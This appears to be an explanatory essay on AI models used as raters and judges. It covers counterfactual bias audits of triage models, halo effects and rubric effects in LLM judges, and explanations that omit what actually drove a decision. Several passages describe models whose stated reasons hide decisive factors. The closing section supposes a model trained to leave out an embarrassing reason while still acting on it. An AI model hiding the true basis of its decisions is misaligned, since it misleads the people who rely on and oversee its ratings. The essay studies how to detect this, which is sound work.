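Participants' ratings of the evidence are more encouraging. When EAVA's answer was wrong, they rated its evidence about as factual as usual but less relevant and less complete. EAVA had typically described the flaw correctly and then misapplied the CVSS rule. A reader who sees the reasons, and not only "availability: high", can accept the description of the flaw and reject the conclusion.

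### Changing one detail about a patient

Bias can be easier to detect in an AI rater than in a person. A researcher can show a language model the same patient twice, changing only the race, and compare the ratings. Nurses never see such pairs, so Sax and colleagues needed millions of records and data on the patients' later treatment to compare how nurses triaged Black and White patients.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, took 9,346 adult cases from a Boston emergency department and made a second version of each with the patient's gender and first name swapped. They asked five models to assign an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level to each version. The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the most stable model, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, the least stable.

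Nemotron's changes in level went in both directions almost equally, so it looks more erratic than biased towards men or women. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level about 2.15 times as often as the male version, and for Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34. Both of these models show a systematic lean that could delay women's care.

Comparing DeepSeek's ratings with outcomes might not have revealed its lean. Young and Matthews checked the levels it assigned against which patients the hospital later admitted, and found hardly any difference in accuracy between men and women. A rater can therefore look fair across whole groups and still rate two otherwise identical patients differently.

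They also used the swaps to test remedies. When they removed the patient's name, age and gender, Gemini changed its level in only 0.5% of pairs, about as often as when they gave it an identical case twice (0.4%). Its agreement with the hospital's triage levels fell only slightly. Removing the same details eliminated DeepSeek's lean, but removing only the name and gender left some of it.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested a wider range of details on ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They started with 352 children's cases and added one fact at a time, such as the family's insurance, housing or language, or how crowded the department was. They prompted the models to ignore such facts, but Qwen2.5-7B still changed its triage level 16% of the time, which fell to 5.3%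 after training on triage cases. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably better.

Some of those changes may not be bias. Aljohani and colleagues compared each case with a version that had no added fact, so a model might react to the presence of an extra sentence rather than to its content. Comparing "uninsured" with "commercially insured" would be a better test. Some added facts, such as arrival by ambulance, could also matter medically.

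The models in Aljohani and colleagues' study returned only a level from 1 to 5, so the team found these patterns without component scores. The researchers did need to run the models, which anyone can download. An outsider who has a company's published ratings but can't run its rating model can't do this test, even if the company also publishes component scores.

Component scores could still show where bias enters a rating. If a model rated the same chest pain as less dangerous in a woman, the difference would appear at the ESI's decision point B, and if it predicted that she would need fewer tests, the difference would appear at C. Component scores could also reveal bias that doesn't change the level. If a model predicted that a man would need four kinds of resource and an otherwise identical woman two, both would be level 3, but the same bias in another case could reduce a woman's predicted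 need from two kinds of resource to one and move her from level 3 to level 4.

Neither study collected component scores, so nobody has shown that such scores would work this way. Asking for them may also change the rating. When Young and Matthews asked their models to reason step by step, all five agreed less with the hospital's levels, and four of the five changed their answers more often after a swap. A hospital that asked its triage model for reasons, to make it easier to check, could make it worse at triage.

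### Scores fitted to a verdict

The main objection to an AI's component scores is that the model may produce its verdict first and then scores that fit it. Some people do this too, like the CVSS user who chose "physical" to force a score down to Low, but one can at least ask a person's colleagues how the score was chosen.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI judges' overall verdicts match their own component scores. On a benchmark that compares two chatbots' answers, four judges scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning switched off.

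They also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. One would expect this if an overall impression had influenced every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Some correlation is natural, because a better answer is often both more correct and more complete. It is harder to believe that correctness and conciseness nearly always go together.

The unexplained variation suggests that the judges' scores often had little to do with their verdicts, which is a different problem from the one in the objection. If the judges had fitted their scores to their verdicts, the scores should have predicted the verdicts well, and often they did not. The judges were older models and the team studied only one benchmark, but a reader can repeat the calculation for any rater that publishes its scores and verdicts.

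Calculating the verdict from the components by a fixed rule removes the mismatch between them, but not the halo effect. A model that has already rated a flaw as serious can still score it slightly too high on every metric, making the total too high even though the arithmetic is correct.

A more promising remedy is to make the model score each component without seeing the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tried this with essays from Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which graders mark on five skills. The paper measured halo as the correlation left between the five scores after accounting for essay quality and judge strictness. When six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate request, the typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

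Human graders find it hard to score each criterion separately, because they can't forget having just given an essay top marks for grammar. A language model starts each new request without that memory, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes separate judgements its default. These take more computation, because the model has to read the case once for every component, and they can change the ratings. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, scoring the criteria separately left the chatbots' ranking unchanged but changed their scores dramatically, which would matter for any rubric with a fixed threshold.

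AI judges don't seem to show more halo than people. When both marked the same English essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human graders. Sunkavalli's original comparison suggested that AI judges might show more halo than trained graders, but it compared Brazilian essays marked by AI with English essays marked by people. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the same-essay comparison came after the first result was known.

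### What a rubric does for an AI judge

A rubric can make AI judges much more consistent, but the effect depends on what they are judging. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when models graded exam answers with a rubric, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Small, cheap models gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less.

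In Sunkavalli's study, the judges also had a rubric, but the choice of judge accounted for 16.7% of the variation. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient model scored essays an average of 30 points higher than the human graders did, and the strictest scored them 189 points lower. On the English essays, each marked by two people, the human graders' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' differed by 15% to 33%.

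This is probably because the exam rubric contained the official answer, which carried nearly all of the rubric's weight, while an essay has no official answer. Most risk ratings are closer to the essay, since no answer key defines how much help to a novice is "meaningful". *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability evaluations, found a similar split within a single rubric. AI judges agreed closely on how well a model had defended against misuse but much less on how harmful its answers were. FUSE reports the judges' agreement separately for each component, so readers can see which part of a rating to doubt.

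Agreement on the order of cases can also hide differences in strictness. Sunkavalli's judges all had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores whether one rater is harsher than another. But harshness matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all students would have passed on the human score but failed on the score from the harshest of the cheap judges. After Sunkavalli corrected that judge's scores using 100 essays marked by people, the figure fell to 10%, but another 16% of students then passed despite failing on the human score.

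Upgrading a model can change the scores too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a company upgraded its rating model, its products could seem safer or more dangerous even if they hadn't changed. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found similar effects when judges marked answers as right or wrong. A more detailed prompt made them 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy rarely changed much. Because the exact model and prompt can change an AI rating, they are part of its rubric, and a company that publishes only the scoring criteria leaves them out.

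Adding criteria may not help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, warns that each new criterion creates more ways for one score to influence another, and that judges tend to ignore whatever the rubric leaves out. A judge using OWASP's ten factors for AI agents might raise the scores for all ten because an agent sounds frightening, and miss a danger that none of them describes.

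### Reasons that leave something out

A model's written reasons may not show readers why it chose each score, because a reason can be accurate without having determined the score. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that change a model's decision without appearing in its explanation. They gave seven models applications for jobs, loans and university places, changed one detail at a time, and checked both the decision and the stated reasons.

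In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, then approved it when a sentence about the applicant's religion changed. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's other strengths in the approval. A reader who saw only one of the explanations would have no reason to object to it.

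Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the cases where the decision flipped, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. These effects are fairly small, and the models did mention many other details that had influenced them. But a small hidden bias can add up over thousands of decisions, and people are least likely to notice this kind by reading explanations.

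A precise rubric would leave less room for unstated considerations to decide a rating. If a rule said that a debt ratio above 40% scores 3, the model could not treat the same ratio as too high for one applicant and acceptable for another without visibly breaking the published rule. Unstated considerations can decide the score more easily when a component is closer to an open question such as "is this a serious concern?"

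However, EAVA's stated reasons apparently help it reach its answers, even though its training examples were written backwards. Pan and colleagues gave a language model the correct CVSS value, asked it to write reasoning that led there, and trained EAVA on the results. When they trained a version to answer without any reasoning, its score for severity labels fell from 0.672 to 0.566, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that the stated reasoning includes everything that influenced the answers.

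If a company trains a model to rate risks and rewards explanations that reviewers like, the model might learn to leave out an embarrassing reason while still acting on it. Changing one detail and running the rating again would still expose the influence, as it did with the loan applications, because that test doesn't depend on the model's explanation.
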